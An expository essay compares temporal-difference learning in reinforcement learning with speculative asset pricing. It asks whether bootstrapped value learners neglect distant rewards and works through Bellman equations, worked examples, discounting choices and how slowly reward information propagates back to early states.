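# Do learners that value states by their next estimate neglect distant consequences?

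## How market prices and temporal-difference learning both value the future

A speculative value learner is a person or program that trains its value of a state towards the next reward plus its current estimate of the next state's value. The standard example in machine learning is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of algorithms that Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, traced back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. A speculator in shares does much the same when she pays a price justified only by what she expects to sell for. Neither looks at the distant payoff directly, so distant consequences might drop out of the valuation. Whether they do depends on an equation that economics and machine learning share.

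### The pricing equation

Take a share that pays a dividend once a year. Econ-ARK's *Canonical Asset Pricing and Rational Bubbles* derives its price from the choice of an investor who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares about the average payoff and not about its spread. At his best choice he is indifferent between spending a little more today and buying one more share, which requires

$$P_t = \frac{E_t[D_{t+1} + P_{t+1}]}{R}.$$

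Here $P_t$ is the price now, $D_{t+1}$ is next year's dividend, $E_t$ is the best forecast given what the investor knows now, and $R$ is the gross return the investor requires (1.05 for five per cent a year). At $R = 1.05$, a share that pays 5 every year is worth 100, because next year's dividend of 5 plus the resale price of 100 is 105, and 105/1.05 is 100.

Dividends beyond next year do not appear in the equation. They enter through $P_{t+1}$, which depends on $P_{t+2}$, and so on. Substituting $T$ times gives

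$$P_t = E_t\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{D_{t+k}}{R^k}\right] + \frac{E_t[P_{t+T}]}{R^T}.$$

If the last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, the price equals the fundamental value, which is the discounted sum of the payoffs the asset will deliver. A dividend forty years away then carries a weight of $1/1.05^{40}$, about 0.14, exactly as the stated rate implies, even though no holder planned more than a year ahead. As Econ-ARK points out, the investor's one-year choice does not force the last term to vanish, and if it doesn't vanish, the price contains a bubble.

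### The same equation for a learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The program finds itself in a *state*, a description of its situation. It acts according to a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and moves to another state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the program can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards weighted down by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, two steps later $\gamma^2$ times as much. True values satisfy the Bellman equation:

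$$v(s) = E[r + \gamma\, v(s')],$$

where $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ the next state. Set $\gamma = 1/R$ and this is the pricing equation, apart from a convention about timing. Economists discount the next dividend by one period, whereas the Bellman equation counts the next reward in full, so the reward that matches a dividend is $D/R$.

The two fields even solve the equation with the same algebra. With a finite number of states, stack the values into a vector $v$, the expected next rewards into a vector $\bar r$, and the probabilities of moving from state to state into a matrix $M$. Then

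$$v = (I - \gamma M)^{-1}\bar r = \bar r + \gamma M \bar r + \gamma^2 M^2 \bar r + \dots$$

and the inverse adds up the rewards at every distance, each with its proper weight. QuantEcon's *Asset Pricing*, a lecture with code for computing prices, obtains the ratio of price to dividend by inverting a matrix of this form, with the growth of dividends folded into the transition probabilities. The solution is unique so long as growth does not outrun discounting. Sutton wrote the correct predictions for a chain that eventually ends as $(I-Q)^{-1}h$, where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and $h$ the outcome to expect from ending on the next step.

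### Learning from the next estimate or from the outcome

The Bellman equation is a condition on correct values. It does not tell a learner how to find them. A learner that has no model of its world keeps a table $V$ of estimates and corrects it from experience. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest TD rule:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,].$$

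The state at time $t$ is $S_t$, the reward on leaving it is $r_{t+1}$, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the residual, or TD error, which is the gap between the estimate and its one-step target. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate.

An outcome-trained learner waits instead. It records the whole discounted reward that followed, $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, and uses that as the target:

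$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,].$$

This is the Monte Carlo method. *Temporal-Difference Learning* contrasts it with TD learning using the example of a commuter who expected a 30-minute drive, has sat in traffic for 25 minutes, and now expects 25 more. The TD rule immediately moves the original estimate towards 50 minutes, while the Monte Carlo rule doesn't change it until the commuter gets home.

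Between these two lies a range of mixed targets. An *n-step return* sums $n$ observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$G_{t:t+n} = r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}).$$

The *λ-return* averages all of these, with weights that fall by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_{t:t+n}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step target remains, and at $\lambda = 1$ only the full outcome. All the targets are built from the same residuals. As long as the table of estimates stays fixed, the gap between an outcome and an estimate is the discounted sum of the residuals along the way.

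### A chain of three states

Suppose a plantation passes through three stages: saplings (A), young wood (B) and mature wood (C). The owner earns nothing until the end of C, when felling brings in 100. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per stage, the true values are 100 for C, 90 for B and 81 for A. Both learners start with a table of zeros and a step size of ½, and learn from one plantation after another.

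In the first run, the TD learner moves from A to B and gets a reward of 0. Its estimate for B is also 0, so its estimate for A doesn't change. The same happens from B to C. At C it gets a reward of 100 and moves its estimate for C halfway there, to 50. The outcome-trained learner makes no updates until the felling, then moves all three estimates halfway to the discounted reward that followed: C to 50, B to 45 and A to 40.5.

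| Runs | TD: A | TD: B | TD: C | Outcome: A | Outcome: B | Outcome: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 22.5 | 75 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 45 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 76.6 | 89.0 | 99.9 | 80.9 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| 20 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

(A learner with $\lambda = ½$ would fall in between. In the first run its target for A gives a weight of ½ to the one-step return, ¼ to the two-step return and the remaining ¼ to the full outcome of 81. That makes 20.25, and A moves to 10.1 straight away.)

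The TD learner starts raising its estimate for the saplings later, because the effect of the 100 moves back only one stage per run. But its estimate for A keeps rising until it equals 0.9 times its estimate for B, which in turn rises until it equals 0.9 times its estimate for C. The saplings end up valued at $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 100$, with the discount applied only twice.

### Why the two methods agree in the end

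The argument is short enough to give in full. TD learning comes to rest when the average residual is zero in every state, that is, when $V(s) = E[r + \gamma V(s')]$. True values satisfy the same equation. Subtract one from the other and the rewards cancel:

$$V(s) - v(s) = \gamma\,E[V(s') - v(s')].$$

Let $m$ be the size of the largest value error in the table. The right-hand side is at most $\gamma m$ in size, so $m \le \gamma m$, which forces $m = 0$ when $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma$ equals 1 but every run eventually ends, the end state's known value of zero also forces $m = 0$. Random rewards do not change the values the learners settle on. If felling brought in 0 or 200 with equal probability, both learners' estimates would still centre on 81, 90 and 100, but they would keep fluctuating around those values unless the step sizes shrank over time.

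Sutton proved a result of this kind in 1988, before anyone had shown that a TD method converged to the right predictions. His theorem covers one-step TD on any chain of states that eventually ends. With a small enough step size, the predictions converge on average to the true expected outcomes from any starting estimates. He also expected the two methods to reach the same evaluations given infinite experience.

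Bootstrapping therefore does not necessarily make a learner neglect the distant future. But the result requires that the learner have a separate table entry for every state and enough data, and that its world be Markov, meaning that the chance of what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the learner got there.

With limited data, TD learning and outcome training give different estimates, and the TD estimates are often better. Sutton imagines a board position that long experience has shown to lose nine times in ten. A player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and then wins by luck. An outcome-trained learner rates the new position as a win, while a TD learner rates it much like the bad position, which is the better guess. In Sutton's experiments on a small random walk, where each learner trained repeatedly on the same ten walks until its estimates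 settled, pure one-step TD had the lowest error and outcome training the highest.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out when this advantage is large in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. In their opening example, a shop tests 100 designs of a web page, all of which lead to one checkout page. Outcome training (Monte Carlo) estimates each design's sales from that design's visitors alone. TD multiplies the design's click rate by the sale rate at checkout, which is estimated from the visitors to all 100 designs. The gain comes entirely from paths that meet, so the two methods give identical estimates if no two paths meet before the end. In a simulated chain of 120 steps with five states at each step, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of the Monte Carlo error, and TD did up to 100 times better at estimating the *difference* in value between two starting states.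 The second figure matters more for choice, because a decision-maker compares options. So a long horizon does not by itself count against bootstrapping, at least with exact tables.

The Markov condition is the easiest to violate. If visitors who arrive from a misleading page abandon their carts more often, the checkout page is really several states treated as one. TD then gives every design the same average sale rate, and more data will not correct the error. Sutton describes the same failure in a game. If the bad position always leads to victory when it follows the new position, the TD learner keeps undervaluing the new position, while the learner trained on outcomes values it correctly. Treating checkout as a separate state for each page design would remove the bias, but the paths would no longer meet, and TD would lose its advantage. The error can go in either direction, with TD undervaluing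 a page that attracts unusually loyal buyers and overvaluing a misleading one.

### Reading a market as a learner

| Market | Learner |
|---|---|
| Condition of the firm and the economy | State |
| Dividend (discounted one period) | Reward |
| Price | Value estimate |
| Fundamental value | True value |
| $1/R$ | Discount factor $\gamma$ |
| Return above the required rate | Residual |
| Speculator who resells after one period | Speculative value learner |
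| Buy-and-hold investor | Outcome-trained learner |

In an example of the row on returns, someone pays 100 for the share that yields 5, and a year later it trades at 103. She now has 108, which is 3 more than the 105 she required. Discounted by one year, that surplus is 2.86, which is the residual of the original price. Traders who bid up shares whose returns keep exceeding the required rate do roughly what the TD rule does with a positive residual. If an investor plans to sell after five years, her valuation corresponds to a five-step return.

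For markets in goods, the correspondence is exact. In a network of firms that pass goods along until consumers use them, the price of a good at each firm can be defined as the extra consumer benefit from one more unit there. That price equals the immediate benefit at that firm plus the prices at the firms it supplies, each weighted by its share of the output. If the good passes through unchanged, this is the Bellman equation of a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent that chooses actions in a Markov world. The firm holding the unit is the state, shipping it to a particular buyer is the action, and the shares that go to each buyer are the policy. The premium one buyer offers over the average is called the advantage of an action in reinforcement learning. Where firms turn one good into another, the conversion rate takes the place of the discount factor.

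The derivation gives the prices that someone with complete knowledge would compute. It does not show that actual traders find them, just as the Bellman equation does not show that a particular algorithm converges. Some learning systems contain literal internal markets, and Sutton classed one of them, John Holland's bucket brigade, as a TD method.

### Where the likeness stops

A TD learner has one table of estimates, while a market has many traders with different information. The repeated substitution that turned next year's price into a sum of dividends relies on the fact that my best forecast today of my own forecast tomorrow is my forecast today. That does not hold when I am forecasting what someone with other information will pay. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) states that price equals expected discounted dividends when all agents are fully rational and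 have the same information. In the experiments of *Machine Spirits* (2026), where language models trade an asset, the market-clearing price depends on six separate forecasts of the next price, and it might settle at the fundamental price (the average dividend divided by the interest rate) or somewhere else.

Textbook traders also forecast differently from TD learners. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) explains that under rational expectations, households predict prices indirectly, by predicting how the whole cross-section of households will change. The paper proposes instead that people forecast prices directly from a few variables. A trader who does this is much closer to a speculative value learner than the textbook trader is.

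Prices include payment for risk. QuantEcon's more general pricing equation replaces the fixed discount factor with a random one, which is higher in bad times, when people want money more urgently. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and the factor is 0.8 in a good year and 1.1 in a bad one. An asset that pays 120 in the good year and 80 in the bad one is worth 92. An asset with the reverse payoffs is worth 98, though both pay 100 on average. An observer who applied the average factor of 0.95 to both would wrongly call the first underpriced and the second overpriced. A standard TD learner would value them equally because it estimates only average returns. A low price on a distant payoff is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless we account for its risk.

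Investors see only one run of history, whereas a program can play its game a million times and visit every state as often as it needs. A company with no planned end also never delivers a complete outcome to learn from, so the buy-and-hold investor only loosely counts as an outcome-trained learner. Even the rewards are hard to interpret. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) notes that dividends are infrequent and that firms smooth them, which hides the state of the business. In its model, agents therefore treat the share price as a stand-in for the dividend and update their beliefs from it, and those beliefs in turn affect the price. A TD learner that evaluates a fixed policy avoids this feedback loop because its estimates don't change the rewards, even when they are wrong.

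A designer can choose a learner's $\gamma$ and change it at will. In a simulated world, the designer can also compute the true values and measure the learner's error. Nobody sets the market's $R$, which moves with interest rates and with the premium that investors demand for risk. Economists have to infer it from the same prices they want to judge. Excess discounting means giving distant payoffs less weight than the stated rate implies. It can therefore be measured directly in a learner, but in a market the measurement is only as good as the model of $R$.

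## What it would mean to neglect distant outcomes

"Neglect" can refer to at least six things. A designer may have chosen to discount the future heavily. A learner may discount more heavily than its designer chose. Information about a distant reward may not have reached the learner yet. Its estimates may get noisier with distance without being biased in either direction. It may respond too strongly to distant prospects. Or its values may be consistent with one another but not depend on any real outcome.

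### A test for neglect

Pick a state, and a reward that arrives $k$ steps after the next one. Raise the expected size of that reward by one unit, leave everything else alone, let the learner train, and see how far its estimate for the state moves. Then divide by $\gamma^k$, which is how far the estimate ought to move:

$$w(k) = \frac{1}{\gamma^k}\,\frac{\partial V(S_t)}{\partial E[r_{t+1+k}]}.$$

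A learner weights rewards correctly if $w(k) = 1$ at every distance. It neglects distant rewards if $w(k)$ is below 1 and falls as $k$ grows, and overreacts to them if $w(k)$ is above 1. If $w(k)$ scatters around 1 across separately trained copies of the learner, their estimates are noisy. The test also covers losses. A learner that underweights a distant loss values the state too highly.

In the plantation example, the states are saplings (A), young wood (B) and mature wood (C), felling brings in 100, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If timber prices rise so that felling brings in 110, the estimates should rise by 10 at C, 9 at B and 8.1 at A.

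| Case | $w$ at C ($k=0$) | $w$ at B ($k=1$) | $w$ at A ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen discounting (0.5 stated, 0.5 used) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess discounting (0.9 stated, 0.8 used) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Information not yet arrived (three runs) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Noise (link off by 10% either way) | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| Overreaction (rise read as a trend) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| No outcome in the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

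An owner who needs money soon might choose a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$. Her estimate for the saplings then rises by only 2.5, but that is exactly $0.5^2 \times 10$, so her weight is 1. A neighbour who discounts at 0.9 would call her short-sighted, because 2.5 is only 31% of 8.1. They want different things, and no experiment on her learning could settle who is right. The test must therefore use the $\gamma$ by which the owner herself would judge the results.

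**Excess discounting.** Here the owner states 0.9, but her algorithm works as if $\gamma$ were 0.8. This can happen even if nobody changes $\gamma$. Amit, Meir and Ciosek proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that TD learning with a lowered discount factor produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as TD learning with the full one plus a penalty on the square of each value, once the rewards and step sizes are rescaled. For 0.8 in place of 0.9, the penalty is $0.0625\,V^2$ and the rewards must be multiplied by 1.125. A designer who adds the penalty to keep estimates stable but doesn't rescale the rewards ends up with weights of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.70, which combine the same decay with an 11% cut in every reward.

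A learner can give a distant outcome too little weight because information about it hasn't arrived yet. A TD learner with a step size of ½ that has already learned the old values needs several runs to adjust to the new price. After three runs its weight for the saplings is 0.13, which looks worse than the excess discounter's 0.79. After ten runs it is 0.95, while the excess discounter's weight stays at 0.79 however many runs follow. We can't tell the two learners apart from one measurement, so the test needs to be repeated as training goes on.

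Suppose each learner makes a random error of 10%, up or down with equal probability, in judging how much of a price rise passes from each stage to the one before. The weights for the saplings are then 1.21, 0.99, 0.99 or 0.81. The standard deviation of the weights grows from 0.10 at B to 0.14 at A. The saplings' weights still average 1, but someone who examined only the learner with a weight of 0.81 would report neglect.

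An owner overreacts if she takes the rise of 10 as the start of a trend and expects 5 more for every stage still to come. She then raises her estimate for the saplings by $0.81 \times 20 = 16.2$, twice what she should.

**No outcome.** Suppose a TD learner's records always break off before the felling. Nothing corrects its estimate for C, so if that estimate started at 60, B settles at 54 and A at 48.6. If it started at 200, A settles at 162. The residuals at A and B are zero either way, and changes in the price of timber don't affect any of the estimates. The estimates can end up far too low or far too high, so this is a different fault from heavy discounting. The weight test can miss a related fault. If a share price consists of correctly valued dividends plus a bubble, a rise in dividends moves the price by the right amount and $w(k)$ is 1, although the price is too high. To detect this,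 we have to compare the level of the estimate with what the asset eventually pays.

### From noise to neglect

Noise can turn into something that looks just like discounting. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, imagine a perfectly patient person who forms an impression of a future reward. The impression is right on average but noisy, so she blends it with what rewards of that kind are usually worth. The best blend gives her impression a weight of

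$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2(t)/\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2(t)$ is the variance of the noise at a delay of $t$ and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the rewards themselves. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, this becomes $D(t) = 1/(1+\alpha t)$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a usual reward of 1, a reward truly worth 3 gets an average estimate of 2 at a delay of 10 and 1.18 at a delay of 100. A reward truly worth ½ gets 0.75 at a delay of 10, which is too high. So the estimates drift towards the usual reward, and towards zero only if the usual reward is zero. The weight test gives $D(t)$ in both cases because it measures how strongly the estimate responds, not whether it is too high or too low.

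It would be odd to call this person irrational, since blending is the best she can do with what she can foresee. But better information should make her act more patiently, whereas it would make no difference to someone who prefers early rewards. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount at 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timings. A plain TD learner does no such blending, though the penalty that Amit and colleagues studied does something close to it by pulling every estimate towards zero.

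### What discounting alone does

The share of its weight that a distant reward keeps depends enormously on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | 5,000 steps away | Steps until the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 |
| 0.995 | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 | 138 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 6,931 |

By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.9999$. Small changes in $\gamma$ can reverse a decision. Suppose a learner can choose a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it values the later reward at 0.73 and takes the immediate one, but with $\gamma = 0.995$, it values the later reward at 1.21 and waits.

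Researchers use values this low on long tasks. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for a simulated humanoid in a maze where an attempt can last 2,000 steps. A reward at the end of an attempt that long would keep about two billionths of its weight, though a good policy reaches the reward sooner. They used 0.9999 for robot-arm tasks of up to 5,000 steps.

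Language models are mostly at the other extreme. They usually get one reward at the end of a response, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 because every response ends. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead used $\gamma < 1$ to reward shorter solutions, and the models matched the accuracy of undiscounted ones with shorter responses. But discounting too heavily can do harm. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a lower discount factor on the reward for correct answers made a model quickly abandon approaches that did not seem to lead to an answer immediately. The developers chose the discount in both experiments, so a learner could respond this way and still have weights of exactly 1.

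### Discounting as a guard against overfitting

Designers also set $\gamma$ below the value they care about because a lower $\gamma$ can give better results even when judged by that value. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why by separating the evaluation discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which we use to judge the results, from the planning discount factor $\gamma$, which the program uses to work out what to do. The program gathers data, estimates the probabilities of moving from state to state, and finds the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact.

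At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best, depending on those probabilities. With ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024. The more policies that could be best, the more likely it is that one looks best only because of chance in the sample. This is overfitting, the same problem as fitting a very flexible curve to a few points.

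Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from planning this way is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of samples for each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The left-hand term is the loss from short-sightedness. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, it is zero at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $98R_{\max}$ at $\gamma = 0.5$. The right-hand term is the loss from relying on a poor model, and its factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ falls from 10,000 to 4 over the same range. More data shrinks only the right-hand term, so the best $\gamma$ should rise with the amount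 of data.

In experiments on 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions each, a program planned from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The results were judged with a discount factor of 0.99, but on average the best discount factor for planning lay between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the number of records. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added that the set of policies under consideration appears to grow gradually with $\gamma$, so adjusting $\gamma$ gives gradual control over the size of that set. Amit and colleagues found a similar benefit for TD learning itself when data were limited, with a lower $\gamma$ bringing the estimates closer to the true values at 0.99.

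A planner that uses a discount factor of 0.5 when the standard is 0.99 neglects the future badly by the weight test, because its weight at $k = 10$ is about 0.001. Yet it chose better than a planner with the correct weights would have, so low weights on distant rewards don't prove that a planner's decisions are bad.

I would not extend this result to long tasks. In these random worlds every action earns something at once, and a few steps are enough to randomize where the program ends up. If the only reward lies 1,000 steps away, planning with a discount factor of 0.5 leaves differences between actions that are far too small to tell from noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which a program learns to adjust a search algorithm while it runs, reports that larger discount factors made it easier to plan far ahead but made learning less stable. Romoff,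 Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, treat the discounted reward as a biased but lower-variance substitute for the total reward, and they try to ease this tradeoff by learning values at several discount factors.

### Hyperbolic discounting

People and animals often discount by something closer to $1/(1+ct)$ than to $\gamma^t$. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many would take the million today. Offered the same sums in 365 or 366 days, many would wait the extra day. The hyperbolic formula with $c = 0.2$ per day produces both choices. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth $0.92 million today, but a year away, the larger sum is worth about 10% more than the smaller. No fixed $\gamma$ can produce both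 choices, because one extra day always multiplies the value by the same number.

The reversal can be reasonable. A discount factor of $\gamma$ is equivalent to no discounting plus a known chance of $1-\gamma$ per step that everything ends. If the person doesn't know how risky the world is, surviving a long time is evidence that it is fairly safe, so her discount rate should fall with distance. If her beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean $c$, she should weight a reward at delay $t$ by exactly $1/(1+ct)$.

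This changes the standard used in the weight test. Fedus and colleagues built a small world in which longer paths lead to larger rewards and an unknown risk can end the journey at any step, with $c = 0.05$. A learner with $\gamma = 0.975$ picked the best path but misjudged the others. Dividing its weights by the hyperbolic ones gives 1.20 for a reward 16 steps away and 0.48 for one 100 steps away, so the learner overweights rewards at middle distances and neglects distant ones.

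One-step learning has difficulty meeting a hyperbolic standard because a chain of one-step valuations multiplies the discounts from each step. If every step carries the hyperbolic weight for one day at $c = 0.2$, which is $1/1.2$, then ten steps give a weight of 0.16, whereas the hyperbolic formula gives 0.33 for ten days. A speculator who sets today's price by applying the one-day discount to tomorrow's price will therefore neglect the future by a hyperbolic standard, even if she makes no mistakes.

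### The argument for systematic neglect

For ordinary exponential discounting, the case against speculative value learners needs four premises:

1. The learner trains its values on later estimates.
2. Those estimates are wrong.
3. Outcomes correct the errors too weakly.
4. The errors lean towards too little weight on distant rewards.

If all four hold, $w(k)$ falls with distance and stays low.

Anyone who can read a learner's training code can check whether it trains on later estimates. Much of robotics does use such learners, and Xu and colleagues note that most methods there that learn from recorded experience use one-step targets. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all reinforcement learning methods for language models instead train on full outcomes, and that hardly anyone has tried bootstrapping.

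We could refute the claim that the estimates are wrong by comparing them with true values in a simulated world. With enough data, the estimates in an exact table pass this test. Xu and colleagues list sources of error in other cases: approximate value functions, optimisation that stops early, and targets that lag behind the latest estimates. But errors alone do not count against bootstrapping, since learners trained on outcomes make them too. According to *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026), TD estimates have no higher variance in the long run than estimates trained on outcomes, though in the worst case the variance is equally high.

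The training target determines how strongly outcomes correct the errors. PPO, a common algorithm for training language models, uses a critic, which estimates values to guide the part that acts. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) notes that the final reward reaches a word fragment $m$ steps earlier with a direct weight of $\lambda^m$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ that is 0.6% after 100 steps, while at $\lambda = 1$ there is no decay. *TPPO* (2026) derives the same decay for any later change in the critic's estimates. No information is lost if the critic's intermediate estimates are right, because they carry it instead, but the outcome hardly corrects them if they are wrong. The premise would fail if $w(k)$ rose to 1 at long distances within a realistic amount of training.

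Most of the disagreement should be about whether the estimates are biased in one direction. Bootstrapping passes overestimates back along the chain as readily as underestimates, so a consistent bias must have another source. Starting every estimate at zero creates a bias, but it fades with training. A penalty that pulls values towards zero creates one that lasts. Xu and colleagues show that when every reward is negative, this pull leaves a residual of the same sign at every step, and the learner underestimates how bad later outcomes will be. However, a learner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic. If two options are both worth 10 and each estimate is independently off by 1 in either direction with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 10.5.

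The lean toward neglect would be refuted if $w(k)$, averaged over many trained copies, were 1 or above at each distance. The experiment should include both gains and losses, because someone who looked only at losses could mistake optimism for neglect. A learner that neglects distant outcomes overvalues states that lead to distant losses and undervalues states that lead to distant gains, while an optimistic learner overvalues both.

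## How slowly reward information reaches early states

In the plantation example, the effect of the felling moved back only one stage per run. Xu and colleagues note that one-step TD in general carries reward information back only one transition per update. John Holland's bucket brigade, in which payments pass back one link at a time, has the same delay. The delay hardly matters with three states, but with a hundred, training can end before the information reaches the first state.

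### How long the value takes to arrive

A short derivation gives the exact delay. Take a chain of states that ends in a single reward of 1, with $\gamma = 1$, so that every state is truly worth 1. All estimates start at zero, and in each run the learner updates the states in the order in which it visits them. Let $V_n(d)$ be the estimate, after $n$ runs, for the state $d$ steps from the end. The learner reaches that state before it updates the next one, so its target is the next state's estimate from the previous run:

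$$V_n(d) = (1-\alpha)\,V_{n-1}(d) + \alpha\,V_{n-1}(d-1), \qquad V_n(0) = 1.$$

Now toss a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, and consider the chance of at least $d$ heads in $n$ tosses. If the last toss is tails, the first $n-1$ tosses must already contain $d$ heads. If it is heads, $d-1$ are enough. The chance therefore obeys the same equation as the estimate, and before the first toss it has the same starting values. So

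$$V_n(d) = P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \ge d).$$

Heads come up $\alpha$ times per toss on average, which means the value needs about $d/\alpha$ runs to travel $d$ steps. An outcome-trained learner has the estimate $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ at every distance. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a state 100 steps from the end, the two compare as follows:

| Runs | One-step TD | Outcome-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.52 |
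| 22 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | $10^{-100}$ | 1.00 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The outcome-trained learner reaches 0.9 in 22 runs, and the TD learner takes about 1,120. Updating the states in reverse order would save the TD learner only about 100 runs, because each state's estimate would still move by only a tenth of the change in the next state's estimate.

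The TD estimate stays flat for hundreds of runs and then climbs quite suddenly. Someone who looked at it after 700 runs would probably conclude that it had settled. Checking the residual at that state would not reveal the mistake, because the neighbouring estimates are still practically zero too.

These probabilities are also the weights $w(k)$ from the test for neglect, with $d = k+1$. The plantation's weights after three runs (0.88, 0.50 and 0.13) are the chances of at least one, two and three heads in three tosses of a fair coin. So the learner does neglect distant rewards, but only temporarily. After 500 runs, it gives practically no weight to a reward 100 steps away and would choose an immediate reward of 0.1 over it.

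That choice can make a temporary fault permanent. Value moves back to earlier states only when the learner travels the route, so a learner that always takes the immediate 0.1 never makes the further runs that would show the long route is worth ten times as much. The binomial formula assumes that the learner keeps visiting the chain, so it applies to a learner that chooses its own route only if something makes that learner keep exploring.

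### Undervaluation or overvaluation

Until reward information reaches a state, the state's estimate is mostly its starting value. If every estimate starts at $c$, then after $n$ runs a state's estimate equals $p + (1-p)c$, where $p$ is the binomial probability. If every estimate starts at 2, the state 100 steps from the end still has an estimate of 1.99 after 800 runs, about twice its true value. A learner with optimistic starting values overvalues early states for exactly as long as one that starts at zero undervalues them.

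Initial estimates of zero can also be optimistic. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no final reward. The state 100 steps from the end is worth −100, but after 500 runs a TD learner that started from zeros estimates it at about −50. Propagation delay can therefore make estimates too high or too low, but experiments that test only final rewards and start from zeros will always show undervaluation.

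Song, Park and Lee (2026) show the delay in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, using a small grid world with a fixed set of recorded moves. They plot the value errors after 1, 3, 10 and 100 updates, with noise added to the targets to imitate an imperfect network. One-step TD has large errors far from the goal. They write that it eventually finds the right values but needs many updates, while targets that span several steps spread value quickly but can lead to wrong values.

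### When the world changes first

If the final reward changes over time, the TD estimate 100 steps before the reward is an average of old rewards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the average lag is about 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 95 runs. The outcome-trained learner's average lag is nine runs.

The effect of this delay depends on how often the reward changes. If the reward switches between high and low every 100 runs, the early state's estimate hardly moves from the midpoint, which may be good enough if the goal is to estimate the long-run average. If it switches every 1,000 runs, the estimate follows the full swing but half a cycle late, so it is highest when the reward is low. Further training doesn't help, because each new value is out of date by the time it reaches the early state.

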